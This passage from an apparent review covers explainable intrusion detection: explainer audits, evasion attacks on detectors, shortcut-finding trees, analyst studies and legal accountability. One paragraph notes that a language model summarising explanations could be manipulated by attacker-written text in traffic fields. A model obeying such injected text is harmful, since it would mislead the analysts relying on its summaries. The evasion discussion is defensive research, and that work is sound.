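El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise the result in the last two rows. In those six settings, ordinary LIME listed the same top features on every run, while the protocol-aware version had a mean overlap of 0.575. Two lists with that overlap share about 73% of their features. They conclude that ordinary LIME's perfect scores masked variability.

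Where ordinary LIME already had an overlap of 1, the protocol-aware version could not improve on it. In the other six settings, repeatability averaged 0.58, up from 0.31 with ordinary LIME. The protocol-aware version was about equally repeatable in both halves of the experiment, while ordinary LIME ranged from 0.15 to 1. Perfect scores are odd for LIME because it samples at random. A fixed random seed on two of the datasets would produce them, but the paper gives neither the seeds nor the number of runs. The protocol-aware version also changed the sampling and the repair at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown.

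The faithfulness score is the correlation between the size of a feature's contribution and the change in the detector's score when the feature is set to its average. With protocol-aware LIME, the faithfulness score changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons, going from positive to negative in four of them. However, setting one feature to its average can produce an impossible row, which is the flaw protocol-aware LIME was meant to fix. Protocol-aware LIME may be less faithful, or it may only be worse at predicting how the detector treats impossible traffic, which analysts don't need to know. El-Mahmoud and colleagues extend their theorem to cover such tests, but settling the question would require a faithfulness test restricted to valid rows.

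### Repairing attacked flows

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also applied the repair to adversarial examples. At ε = 0.1, FGSM made the neural network misclassify 63.7% of the flows it had classified correctly. After repair, the rate was 51.5%. For PGD, the rate fell from 74.6% to 58.8%.

This is a weak defence, and its results are more useful as a check on the feature-space experiments described earlier. Requiring the rows to obey a few arithmetic and protocol rules removed about a fifth of the attacks' success. Some of the rows that still succeeded may be impossible to send, but FGSM and PGD also used part of their perturbation budget on changes that the repair undid. An adaptive attacker would avoid this by searching only among valid rows, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave that attack for future work.

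They also measured how similar a flow's explanation remained after FGSM and repair. At ε = 0.1, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.52 for protocol-aware DeepLIFT and −0.07 for the ordinary version. For SHAP, the protocol-aware version scored lower than the ordinary one, at 0.17 against 0.29. High similarity isn't obviously what an operator should want here, because a faithful explanation ought to change if the attack has changed the label.

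The top-ranked feature in an explanation was rarely one that the attack had changed. This happened in 15% of cases for protocol-aware LIME, 6% for ordinary LIME and none for ordinary SHAP. FGSM changes every feature with a non-zero gradient, so these rates are surprisingly low. The paper doesn't explain which features counted as changed.

### Explainers that disagree

Explanation methods rarely give the same reasons for a decision, although an auditor might trust them more if they did. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 12 combinations of detector and explanation method in pairs, and the average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31 on each dataset. Two combinations typically shared about two of their top five features. Some disagreement is legitimate, since different detectors can rely on different features. But LIME and SHAP explanations of the same neural network on NSL-KDD also disagreed,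 with a correlation of −0.14.

The protocol-aware combinations agreed more with one another (0.37 on average) than the ordinary ones did (0.22), partly because they share assumptions. Protocol-aware DeepLIFT and integrated gradients explain the same network and choose their reference flows by the same rule. Their correlation reached 0.97 on one dataset, but two methods with the same bad reference would agree just as well.

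*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) compared four explanation methods on real alerts from the security centre of Tallinn University of Technology. Suricata, a signature-based IDS, had raised the alerts over 60 days in 2022, and people had labelled groups of them important or irrelevant. An LSTM trained to predict these labels got 3,985 of 4,000 test cases right. The model ranks existing alerts, so the results may not carry over to a detector that reads traffic.

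| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Largest change after a small input change | Analysts' five features found in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 3.4 |

DeepLIFT did best on all three measures, and Kalakoti and colleagues suggest preferring it. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with ordinary methods, however, SHAP was the most faithful for a neural network (0.63) and DeepLIFT came third (0.51). The SHAP software in the Tallinn study extends DeepLIFT by averaging over many reference inputs, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.40 may come largely from the choice of reference. A test that overwrites features with DeepLIFT's reference values would favour DeepLIFT.

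The last column compares each explanation with five features that the centre's analysts consider important. A match makes an explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should not match. The study also measures the share of the total contribution that falls on the analysts' features. This measure is unusable because positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel in the denominator, which makes some shares very large. DeepLIFT's average share was 0.78, with a standard deviation of 25.

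### The cost of explaining every flow

Tolay measured how long SHAP takes on tree-based detectors. Before training, Tolay removed exact duplicates, which made up 55% of the rows in CICIoT2023. The times are for explaining 5,000 flows on an ordinary computer. The other figures are from a test with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows.

| Detector | F1 score | False-alarm rate | Time for SHAP |
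|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.981 | 0.97% | 5.6 seconds |
| Random forest | 0.983 | 0.23% | 700.8 seconds |
| XGBoost | 0.984 | 0.46% | 1.5 seconds |

The three detectors are almost equally accurate, but explaining the forest took 476 times as long as explaining XGBoost. The forest's trees could be 20 levels deep and XGBoost's only 8, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The first section's network has a million flows a day, and explaining them all would take about five minutes with XGBoost and 39 hours with the forest. Avoiding impossible queries can make explanations far slower. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' protocol-aware SHAP took about two seconds per flow on XGBoost, compared with 0.0001 seconds for ordinary SHAP.

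To save time without ignoring missed attacks, Tolay tested a policy that explains every alert and any flow labelled benign whose estimated attack probability exceeds a low threshold. For XGBoost, a threshold of 0.65% covered 95% of the missed attacks and reduced the work by 23% on the balanced test. The saving was under 3% on a test set of mostly attacks, because the policy explains nearly all attacks. Both figures imply that it explains about 53% of benign flows, so it would save nearly half the work on a normal network, where almost everything is benign. However, Tolay set the threshold using ordinary missed attacks, so an intruder who deliberately pushes the probability below 0.65% avoids both the alert and the explanation.

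The forest's explanations were also the most stable. Tolay slightly changed nine features of 100 flows, kept only the changes that left the label the same and the probability nearly the same, and compared the top five features before and after. The mean Jaccard overlap was 0.89 for the forest, 0.87 for the decision tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. XGBoost's median was 0.67, meaning one of the five features was replaced. These tests may include impossible rows too. The nine features include the smallest, average and largest packet sizes, which are all equal in a flood of identical packets, so changing them separately usually puts them out of order.

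### Extracting a decision tree from a black box

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also used protocol-aware integrated gradients to rank the input features and discard 90.5% of them. The median F1 score of four retrained classifiers fell by only 0.9 points. Such a small drop may mean that the detection task is easy, or that the classifiers are using a shortcut in the data.

A tool called Trustee helps an expert find out which. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, designed it to describe a whole detector instead of one decision. It works as follows:

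1. Run the detector on its training data and record its labels.
2. Train a decision tree on a random sample, typically 30%, to predict those labels.
3. Find the flows where the tree and the detector disagree, and add them to the training data with the detector's labels.
4. Repeat the second and third steps about 50 times and keep the tree that matches the detector best.
5. Cut this tree down to the few branches that handle the most flows.
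6. Repeat the whole procedure about ten times and choose the tree that agrees most with the others.

An expert then reads the tree and looks for rules that make no sense. In one case, a neural network distinguished VPN connections from other traffic almost perfectly, using the first 784 bytes of each session. Trustee produced a tree that matched all of the network's decisions on the test data with three questions, about bytes 43, 47 and 49. Most of the VPN recordings lacked the Ethernet header that all the other recordings had, so these bytes held different kinds of data in the two classes, and the network could succeed by recognising the file format.

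A second model read the individual bits of packet headers from CIC-IDS-2017, with an F1 score of 0.999. Its tree began with bits of the time-to-live value, which differed for attacks because they came from outside the network and from machines with particular operating systems. Jacobs and colleagues removed one prominent field after another, retraining the model each time, until only the TCP options were left and the F1 score was still 0.990. They then tested the original model on traffic from their own campus, with labels based on Suricata's alerts. It detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and only 14% of the port scans. The tree showed that the model identified a scan by the absence of a second packet, but most of the campus scans had a second packet.

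This is stronger evidence for explanations than any score in the audits above, because the trees gave Jacobs and colleagues specific suspicions they could test on new or altered traffic. The suspicions were right in general but sometimes wrong in detail. When the researchers overwrote the three bytes in the VPN tree, the network's accuracy did not change, although the tree would have misclassified every VPN session. The network had other shortcuts, and its accuracy fell to about chance only after they altered the first 128 bytes.

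A random forest detected Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. The decision tree used to explain the forest had the rule that the server sends a very large packet. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with packets of the same size but closed each connection promptly. The forest missed all of them, although they matched the tree's rule.

A tree can therefore match a detector on every available flow and still mispredict how the detector will respond when traffic changes, which is what matters for evasion. Jacobs and colleagues also make clear that the audit can prove a detector unreliable by finding a shortcut, but can't prove that a detector is sound.

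### Detectors with built-in explanations

Another option is to build a detector whose explanation comes from the same calculation as its label. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called XSEC. During training, XSEC learns ten typical patterns, called prototypes, for each class, and a mask for each prototype that selects a few features. To classify a flow, it applies each mask, uses a neural network to convert the selected features into a list of numbers, and measures how similar the list is to that mask's prototype. These similarities alone determine the label. The explanation is the sum of the masks for the chosen class's best-matching prototypes, weighted by their similarity.

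On a network intrusion dataset, XSEC was 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.5% for the best conventional network. XSEC took about 5 seconds to classify and explain the test flows, while SHAP took 294 seconds. The rule-generating system described earlier, xNIDS, took two hours, and a simpler gradient method took 1.5 seconds. XSEC always gives the same explanation for the same flow, as does any method without random sampling. LIME's top ten features overlapped by 42% between two runs, while two random lists of ten from the dataset's 39 features would overlap by 26% on average.

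XSEC is only partly transparent. The masks are the same for every flow, so if an explanation combines the three best of ten prototypes, there are only 120 possible combinations for each class. All the features within a mask get the same weight. The network that compares these features with the prototype is a black box, so an analyst learns which features it could use but not how it used them.

The time-to-live value is 31 in most of the dataset's benign flows and usually higher in malicious ones. Shreekumar and colleagues count it in XSEC's favour that it ranked this value among the top three features for two example flows, while LIME and SHAP ranked it between 8th and 31st. But LIME and SHAP were explaining a different network, which may have relied on the value less. The researchers also acknowledge that the pattern is specific to the dataset, so XSEC's explanation revealed a shortcut.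 In their examples of errors, XSEC flagged a benign flow whose time-to-live value was 254. An operator who saw that explanation would have good reason to remove the feature and retrain.

XSEC was tested for resistance to attack only on phishing websites, where FGSM fooled it 14% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 47% at ε = 0.3. Adaptive attacks on its explanations were left for future work.

An ordinary decision tree is a serious alternative to a black-box model with explanations added afterwards. Tolay's tree had an F1 score within 0.003 of XGBoost's. The explanation for any label is the path of at most 20 comparisons that produced it, so its faithfulness needs no test. However, the tree raised about twice as many false alarms as XGBoost. On a busy network that could outweigh the benefit, but operators should measure the difference before they choose a black box.

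Language models can make any of these explanations easier to read, but they add a step that may introduce errors. Suppose a model receives the SHAP values 1.8, 0.8 and 0.2 from the three-feature example and writes, "This laptop sent an unusually large amount of data, which suggests that someone is stealing files." The feature values and the largest contribution support the claim about data volume, but nothing in the detector's calculation supports the guess about intent. An auditor would have to check both that the text matches the SHAP values and that the SHAP values match the detector. Fluent text can make this harder, because an unsupported clause in a sensible paragraph is harder to spot than a wrong number in a table. Attackers may also be able to manipulate the explanation if the prompt includes text they wrote, such as a web address from the traffic. The record should keep the original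 attributions alongside the text so that auditors can compare them.

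## Studies of security analysts who use explanations

A faithful explanation is useful in practice only if it helps someone make a better decision. Studies with people are fewer and smaller than experiments on datasets, and several measure opinions or speed instead of whether decisions are correct.

### How an analyst handles an alert

Many organisations send their alerts to a security operations centre (SOC). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. First-tier analysts sort the incoming alerts, second-tier analysts investigate the serious ones, and third-tier analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats.

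*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on two doctoral students who joined a university SOC as first-tier analysts during a study of about fourteen months. For a typical alert, the analyst looks up the suspicious outside address in threat-intelligence services, then searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it. The analyst uses a third system to match the internal address to a device and a fourth to match the device to a person, then decides whether the alert reflects a real intrusion and writes the reasons in a ticket. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between systems and only a small part of it on the judgement itself.

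An explanation could change what the analyst checks first. In the first section's three-feature example, outbound bytes had by far the largest SHAP value, so an analyst might start by checking where the laptop sent its data. But the SHAP values can't show whose laptop it is or whether a backup was due, and such facts often settle the case. An analyst who finds the explanation convincing might also skip these checks, which saves time if the detector is right but leaves its mistake uncorrected if it is wrong.

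### What practitioners wanted in 2022

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Fourteen had used or designed machine-learning tools. Their main complaint was false alarms, which could make customers drop a product. They were more tolerant of missed attacks, since every tool misses some and another tool may catch them. Only four named resistance to adversarial attacks as a factor in choosing a tool. Participants generally thought rules were easier to evade than learned models.

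The interviewers then described four kinds of explanation. The table gives the number of participants, out of 18, behind each answer.

| Explanation | Had met it before | Thought it would help | Would use it to check the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Similar past examples | 3 | 16 | 3 |
| The model's confidence | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| Highlighted history | 4 | 16 | 2 |

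Most of this approval was for explanations participants had never used. Participants expected explanations to help most when they could compare them with something, such as their own idea of what the model should rely on or a recent attack they had handled.

Ten participants wanted explanations to show whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the attack. Attributions mainly serve the first purpose. One manager compared machine learning to a "check engine light", which signals a problem but not what to do about it. The manager wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but also thought such specific advice was risky. The faulty blocking rules described earlier support that worry.

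Some participants feared that explanations would give analysts too much information. An engineer worried that a wrong explanation could convince an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm. Rules weren't always clear either, and analysts sometimes had to find the person who wrote a complex rule and ask what it meant.

Seven of the 18 participants were managers and only two were analysts, so the study is better evidence of what people who buy, build and run these tools wanted than of how analysts use explanations. The interviews ended before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

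Since then, language models have begun to gather the context that Mink and colleagues' participants asked for. Banstola and colleagues built an agent that carries out the four lookups and drafts a report. Experienced analysts could use it on real alerts for the last four months of the study, and they reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. Adoption rose when the researchers presented the evidence in an easily verified form, and they later added screenshots of each lookup. The agent explains a case with evidence from outside the detector, which analysts can check without understanding the detector.

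Ndichu and colleagues' survey of 87 core studies still finds barriers much like those in the interviews. Explanations often fit poorly into analysts' tools, use terms that don't correspond to security concepts, and slow down live investigations.

### Measuring warranted and blind reliance

Ndichu and colleagues describe two risks of opaque systems. Analysts may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias, or they may dismiss output they should have believed. In one large SOC they cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were related to real attacks. An analyst there who dismissed every alert would almost always be right, so an analyst can have a high rate of correct decisions and still miss every intrusion.

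Researchers can separate good reliance from bad by asking people for a decision before and after they see the machine's advice. Two measures then look at the cases where the person and the machine disagreed at first:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to a correct machine}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the machine right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person resisted a wrong machine}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the machine wrong}}$$

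RAIR stands for relative positive AI reliance and RSR for relative positive self-reliance. Someone who always follows the machine has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse.

For example, suppose an analyst reviews 20 alerts, and the detector is right on 14 of them. The analyst is wrong at first on four of those 14 and adopts the detector's answer on two, for a RAIR of 0.5. On the other six alerts, the analyst is right at first on three and keeps only one of those answers, for an RSR of 0.33. The analyst has 13 correct answers both before and after seeing the advice, so accuracy alone does not show that the advice corrected two decisions and spoiled two others.

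Both measures leave out a case that matters for evasion, in which an analyst first agrees with a wrong label but rejects it after noticing something odd in the explanation.

### Conversation or dashboard

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) used these measures in an experiment on a detector for drone networks. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but the paper doesn't say that any were security analysts. A third saw only the detector's verdicts. Another third had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals, plots of each feature's general effect and a tool for trying out changes. The rest could ask questions in a chat, where the language model Llama 3.1 ran the same explanation methods and summarised the results.

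Everyone reviewed the same 20 alerts. The detector was right on 14 and wrong on six, and the researchers chose the alerts so that its confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

The chat had slightly higher average ratings than the dashboard for understanding (3.78 against 3.68), usefulness (4.10 against 3.90) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). The participants' decisions differed more:

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
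|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Accepting every verdict would have given 0.70 correct decisions. The chat group did about as well as that, and the dashboard group slightly better.

If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the agreement and accuracy figures also show where the improvement came from. On average, people without explanations accepted 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. Dashboard users accepted 13.0 correct and 4.2 wrong verdicts, and chat users accepted 13.0 and 4.8. The explanations therefore made people more willing to accept correct verdicts, but neither interface helped them reject more of the wrong ones, which is what matters for a defence against evasion.

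Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the chat may increase over-reliance, perhaps because fluent answers discourage people from checking the evidence. The comparison with no explanation supports this conclusion reasonably well. Support from the dashboard comparison is much weaker, because RSR varied so widely among participants (standard deviations of 0.44 for the dashboard and 0.29 for the chat) that a difference of 0.18 between groups of 19 could easily be chance.

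Some of the reported test statistics also look too large. Given the published averages and standard deviations, a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether groups differ, should give a statistic of roughly 10 for RSR with 57 participants, but the paper reports 38. The statistic for accuracy is about as expected, so the reliance tests may have treated several measurements from each person as independent. By the same rough estimate, the differences in RAIR could also be due to chance.

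### Four styles of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) studied 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, with four alerts for each of four explanation styles. One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar, and another gave a reason in two or three sentences. The counterfactual style described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. The combined style showed the confidence bar first and the written reason on request.

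| Measure | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The 24 participants made 96 decisions with each style, so the difference between 78% and 82% is about four decisions. Rajhans found that it was not statistically significant. Participants did significantly better with either style than with the confidence bar or the written reason alone. Counterfactuals took longer and felt like more work, possibly because participants stopped to test the AI's logic.

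The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that any of the four styles is better than no explanation. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. Calibration means trusting correct recommendations more than wrong ones, and the paper doesn't report how often the AI was wrong. Without that information, readers can't calculate RAIR or RSR from the results. Rajhans also calls the changed decisions in the combined style justified, although the stated definition counts every change, including those from right to wrong.

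Rajhans reports that novices tended to accept the written reasons uncritically, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' concern about fluent text. However, Rajhans does not give separate scores for analysts and students. Rajhans also recommends that the system record which explanations an analyst opened before acting, which is directly relevant to auditing decisions. Such a log would show that an explanation was on the screen, but not that it influenced the decision.

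### The claim that validation rose from 61% to 94%

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* states that rule-based explanations raised analysts' alert-validation rates from 61% to 94%, and cites a 2021 paper by Mahbooba and others. This is the largest reported benefit of explanations in this field, but no visible experiment supports it.

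That paper trained a decision tree on the KDD Cup 1999 dataset, ranked the features, listed some of the tree's rules and compared its accuracy with that of two other classifiers. It argues that security staff would find the rules easy to understand, but it describes no experiment with analysts and reports no validation rate. The two figures may come from another study that the authors cited wrongly. Until someone identifies that study, its design can't be confirmed and the figures shouldn't count as evidence.

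### Trust, speed and correct decisions

Different designs can do best on trust, speed and correctness, although researchers often treat all three as signs of the same benefit. Rajhans's participants were fastest with the written reasons but made more correct decisions with counterfactuals. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the dashboard and chat groups reported almost the same trust, but the chat group accepted more of the wrong verdicts.

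In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh asked nine domain experts to evaluate a detector with LIME explanations. Experts can judge whether an explanation is clear or plausible, but finding out whether it improves their decisions requires a test with known answers.

The evidence on speed is more encouraging, though it comes from two studies of whole AI assistants that don't isolate the effect of explanations. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their agent saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time per ticket. They compared measured times with analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. Analysts also chose when to use the agent, so it may have handled the easier tickets. Ndichu and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot with 149 novices, who worked about 26% faster and 7% more accurately with it. Microsoft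 evaluated its own product, and the trial wasn't blinded.

The high rate of reuse in Banstola and colleagues' study doesn't show that the reports were correct either, because an analyst who believes a wrong report will reuse it too. To measure how often the reports were correct, the researchers would need an independent answer for each ticket, including those that analysts closed as harmless.

### An experiment on catching evasion

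None of these studies deliberately showed analysts either traffic altered to evade a detector or falsified explanations of such traffic. The six wrong verdicts in the drone experiment were ordinary errors. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a test of misleading explanations for wrong AI answers, but it measures the attack's success by how much people say they trust the answers.

Because successful evasion raises no alert, the analysts in a suitable experiment would have to review flows that the detector had labelled benign, as someone hunting for missed intrusions might. The researchers would alter the packets of working attacks, confirm that the attacks still did their harm, and mix the flows that evaded the detector with ordinary traffic. They would then assign working analysts at random to one of four groups. Every group would see the usual logs and the detector's score, along with:

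- nothing more;
- a list of the flow's most unusual feature values;
- the flow's SHAP values; or
- false SHAP values that resemble those of ordinary benign traffic.

If the SHAP group caught more crafted flows than the first group but no more than the second, a simple list of unusual values would work as well as SHAP. The fourth group would show how much harm a falsified explanation can do. Some of the attacks should also be adaptive, with packets chosen to keep both the score and the true SHAP values ordinary.

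The main result would be the share of crafted flows that analysts catch, alongside the share of benign flows they wrongly flag. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because an analyst who accepted every benign label would still be right about most flows. The researchers should also record each analyst's decision before and after the explanation, to count how often it helped analysts spot a wrong label they had first accepted.

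Such an experiment needs more analysts than the existing studies had. Suppose that analysts catch 30% of crafted flows without explanations and 45% with SHAP values. If all the judgements were independent, each group would need to judge about 160 crafted flows for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Judgements by the same person tend to be alike, so more are needed in practice. If each analyst sees ten crafted flows and the correlation between one analyst's judgements is 0.1, each group needs about 31 analysts, or 124 across the four groups.

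Ten crafted flows among 200 would still be a far higher proportion than analysts see at work, and people may search harder when they find something every few minutes. Repeating part of the experiment with ten crafted flows among 1,000 would show how quickly their vigilance declines, but it would take several more shifts of each analyst's time.

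## Legal duties and the case for accountable detection

An operator might owe someone an account of what the detector did even if explanations never helped an analyst catch an evasion attack. Supporters of explainable detection give several reasons for this, often without distinguishing them, although the reasons concern different people with different needs.

### Who needs an answer

Suppose an IDS automatically cuts off a hospital's records server. The hospital will ask who approved automatic blocking, how often it had blocked harmless traffic in tests, and why nobody had exempted the server. It can get most of these answers from a test report and a named person with authority over the system, but none from SHAP values for the blocked flow. Explanations could have helped before deployment, since an audit like that of Jacobs and colleagues might have exposed a shortcut in the detector. The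 Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* similarly describes explanations as useful for important decisions by simple algorithms, but for complex algorithms it suggests confidence measures, error analysis or proof that the operator followed its own rules.

A person whose connection an IDS blocks may want to contest the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge a wrong or unfair decision when they can't see the reasons for it. BEUC is concerned with credit, insurance and jobs, but the argument also applies to an employee whose laptop loses its connection. An employee who is told "Your laptop sent 22 megabytes to an outside server at two in the morning" can reply that this was a backup, and an analyst can check both statements without knowing how the detector works.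 An attribution helps the operator choose which facts to disclose, because a list of 40 feature values would leave the employee guessing what to rebut. If the IDS blocks the same backup every night, the dispute is about the detector, and someone will have to explain the model.

Investigators reconstructing an incident need the packets, the feature row and the exact model. With those they can rerun the detector and compute any explanation they want, including with methods invented since the incident. A stored explanation is therefore mostly redundant. But an explanation that an analyst saw before acting belongs in the record even if it was wrong, because it may have influenced the analyst.

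The last argument comes from zero trust. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) describes a policy engine that decides on each access request and logs the decision. *Explainable Adversarial Mitigation Framework for Zero-Trust Cyber Warfare* lists accountability among its aims, but the results in its abstract don't measure it. Under zero trust, an operator has to verify the user, the device and the request, and credentials and logs are enough for that. Extending the doctrine by analogy, so that operators don't trust a model by default either, would be a reason to test the model. The operator would also have to verify any explanation that the model's supplier could have falsified.

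### Accountability without opening the model

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. For machine learning it is plainly insufficient, because the code shows how the model learned, not the rule it learned. Even someone who can read the rule may not know whether the operator used it in their case. The paper calls for designers to build systems that can prove procedural regularity, meaning that the operator announced a set of rules and applied them consistently.

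One of their tools is a cryptographic commitment. Before deployment, the operator computes

$$c = H(m \,\Vert\, r)$$

where $m$ is the model file, $r$ is a long random string, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The operator deposits $c$ with an outside body and keeps $m$ and $r$. Nobody can work out the model from $c$, and the operator can't in practice find a second model that gives the same $c$. In a dispute, an auditor receives $m$ and $r$ in confidence, recomputes $c$, runs the recorded flow through the model and compares the scores. A zero-knowledge proof can go further and convince the auditor that the committed model produced the score without revealing the model at all.

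For the three-feature detector, $m$ would hold the weights, the constant and the alert threshold. If the operator blocked the flow at (1.2, 0.8, 0.4), the auditor would get the recorded score of 0.8 and know that nobody had changed the weights afterwards to justify the block.

The flow that FGSM altered, at (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), passes the same audit. The committed model gives it −0.1, and the operator followed the announced rule by letting it through. An evasion attack succeeds without any irregularity, so a proof of regularity can't reveal it. Kroll and colleagues say that regularity doesn't make a rule a good one. A supplier could commit to a detector with a hidden rule against one country and then apply it consistently.

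Kim (2017) similarly objects in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code. For example, an IDS that learned mostly from the traffic of office staff might keep disconnecting colleagues who work abroad. Each disconnection would follow the committed rule, so the pattern would appear only when someone compared how often each group was disconnected. That comparison requires good logs but no explanation of the model.

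### Detectors that people can read

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. A simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and its readers don't know which. Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. In one of Rudin's examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use.

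Flow features are structured and mostly meaningful, so Rudin's argument for readable models seems to fit intrusion detection well. Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0*, that readable models perform very poorly on data with many features. That claim is too sweeping, since Tolay's decision tree came within 0.003 of XGBoost's F1 score. Khan and colleagues also count random forests as readable, which is hard to accept when the trees can be 20 levels deep.

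However, the tree raised about twice as many false alarms. On the first section's network, this would add about 5,100 false alerts a day, or 425 hours of work at five minutes each. Rudin might reply that the engineers should try harder before they give up on a readable model, and nobody has shown that they would fail with this dataset.

Rudin's argument also doesn't address how intruders can change the size of their packets to suit a published rule, whereas defendants in court can't change their age.

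### Letting different people see different parts

Openness helps attackers, and Kroll and colleagues accept that some processes need partial secrecy. Their examples are the selection of tax returns for audit and of air travellers for extra screening. An operator can deal with much of the problem by giving each person only what that person needs:

| Person | Sees | Doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked user | The traffic in question, the length of the block, how to appeal | Score, threshold, SHAP values |
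| Analyst | The above, plus score, threshold and SHAP values | Model file |
| Auditor | The above, plus the model, its reference data and its test results | Traffic unrelated to the audit |
| Regulator or court | Whatever the dispute requires, in confidence | – |

The blocked user may be the intruder, which is why the first row is so short. But secrecy gives limited protection to an IDS that blocks automatically, because each block gives the intruder information. An intruder looking for the largest transfer that gets through can halve the remaining range with each attempt, and seven attempts narrow it to less than 1% of its original size. Telling the user that the laptop "sent an unusual amount of data" reveals which feature to try, but the intruder still has to search for the limit. Someone should probably investigate any machine that triggers seven blocks in a row, even if its user has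 an explanation.

At least one outside party must still see everything, so that a dishonest supplier can't use secrecy to avoid scrutiny, and that party must protect its archive from leaks.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers an IDS

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category, in point 2 of Annex III, is AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's examples page, *Critical Infrastructure*, describes a system that monitors a power grid's network traffic and alerts security staff to intrusions. The Commission doesn't consider this system high-risk, because it serves only cybersecurity and works independently of the systems that control the physical grid.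 Most IDSs resemble this example, so they probably fall outside this category.

However, the boundary isn't firm. The same page lists a system that finds anomalies in a grid's operating data as high-risk if it supports decisions such as shutdowns, but lists a very similar system as not high-risk if a human operator checks the anomalies. These examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In the general principles section, the Commission notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

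A recital can't override an article. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a paragraph under which any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component. If an IDS automatically blocks suspicious traffic between a control room and the valves of a water plant, a false alarm could stop an urgent command. Such an IDS differs from the Commission's example, which only alerts staff and is separate from physical control, and lawyers could argue either way about whether its cybersecurity purpose still exempts it.

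An IDS might also count as high-risk if it scores employees as possible insider threats, because Annex III includes AI that monitors and evaluates the behaviour of workers.

The Act doesn't apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a detector built only for military networks, like the one in the zero-trust framework, is exempt. It would lose this exemption if its maker also sold it to hospitals.

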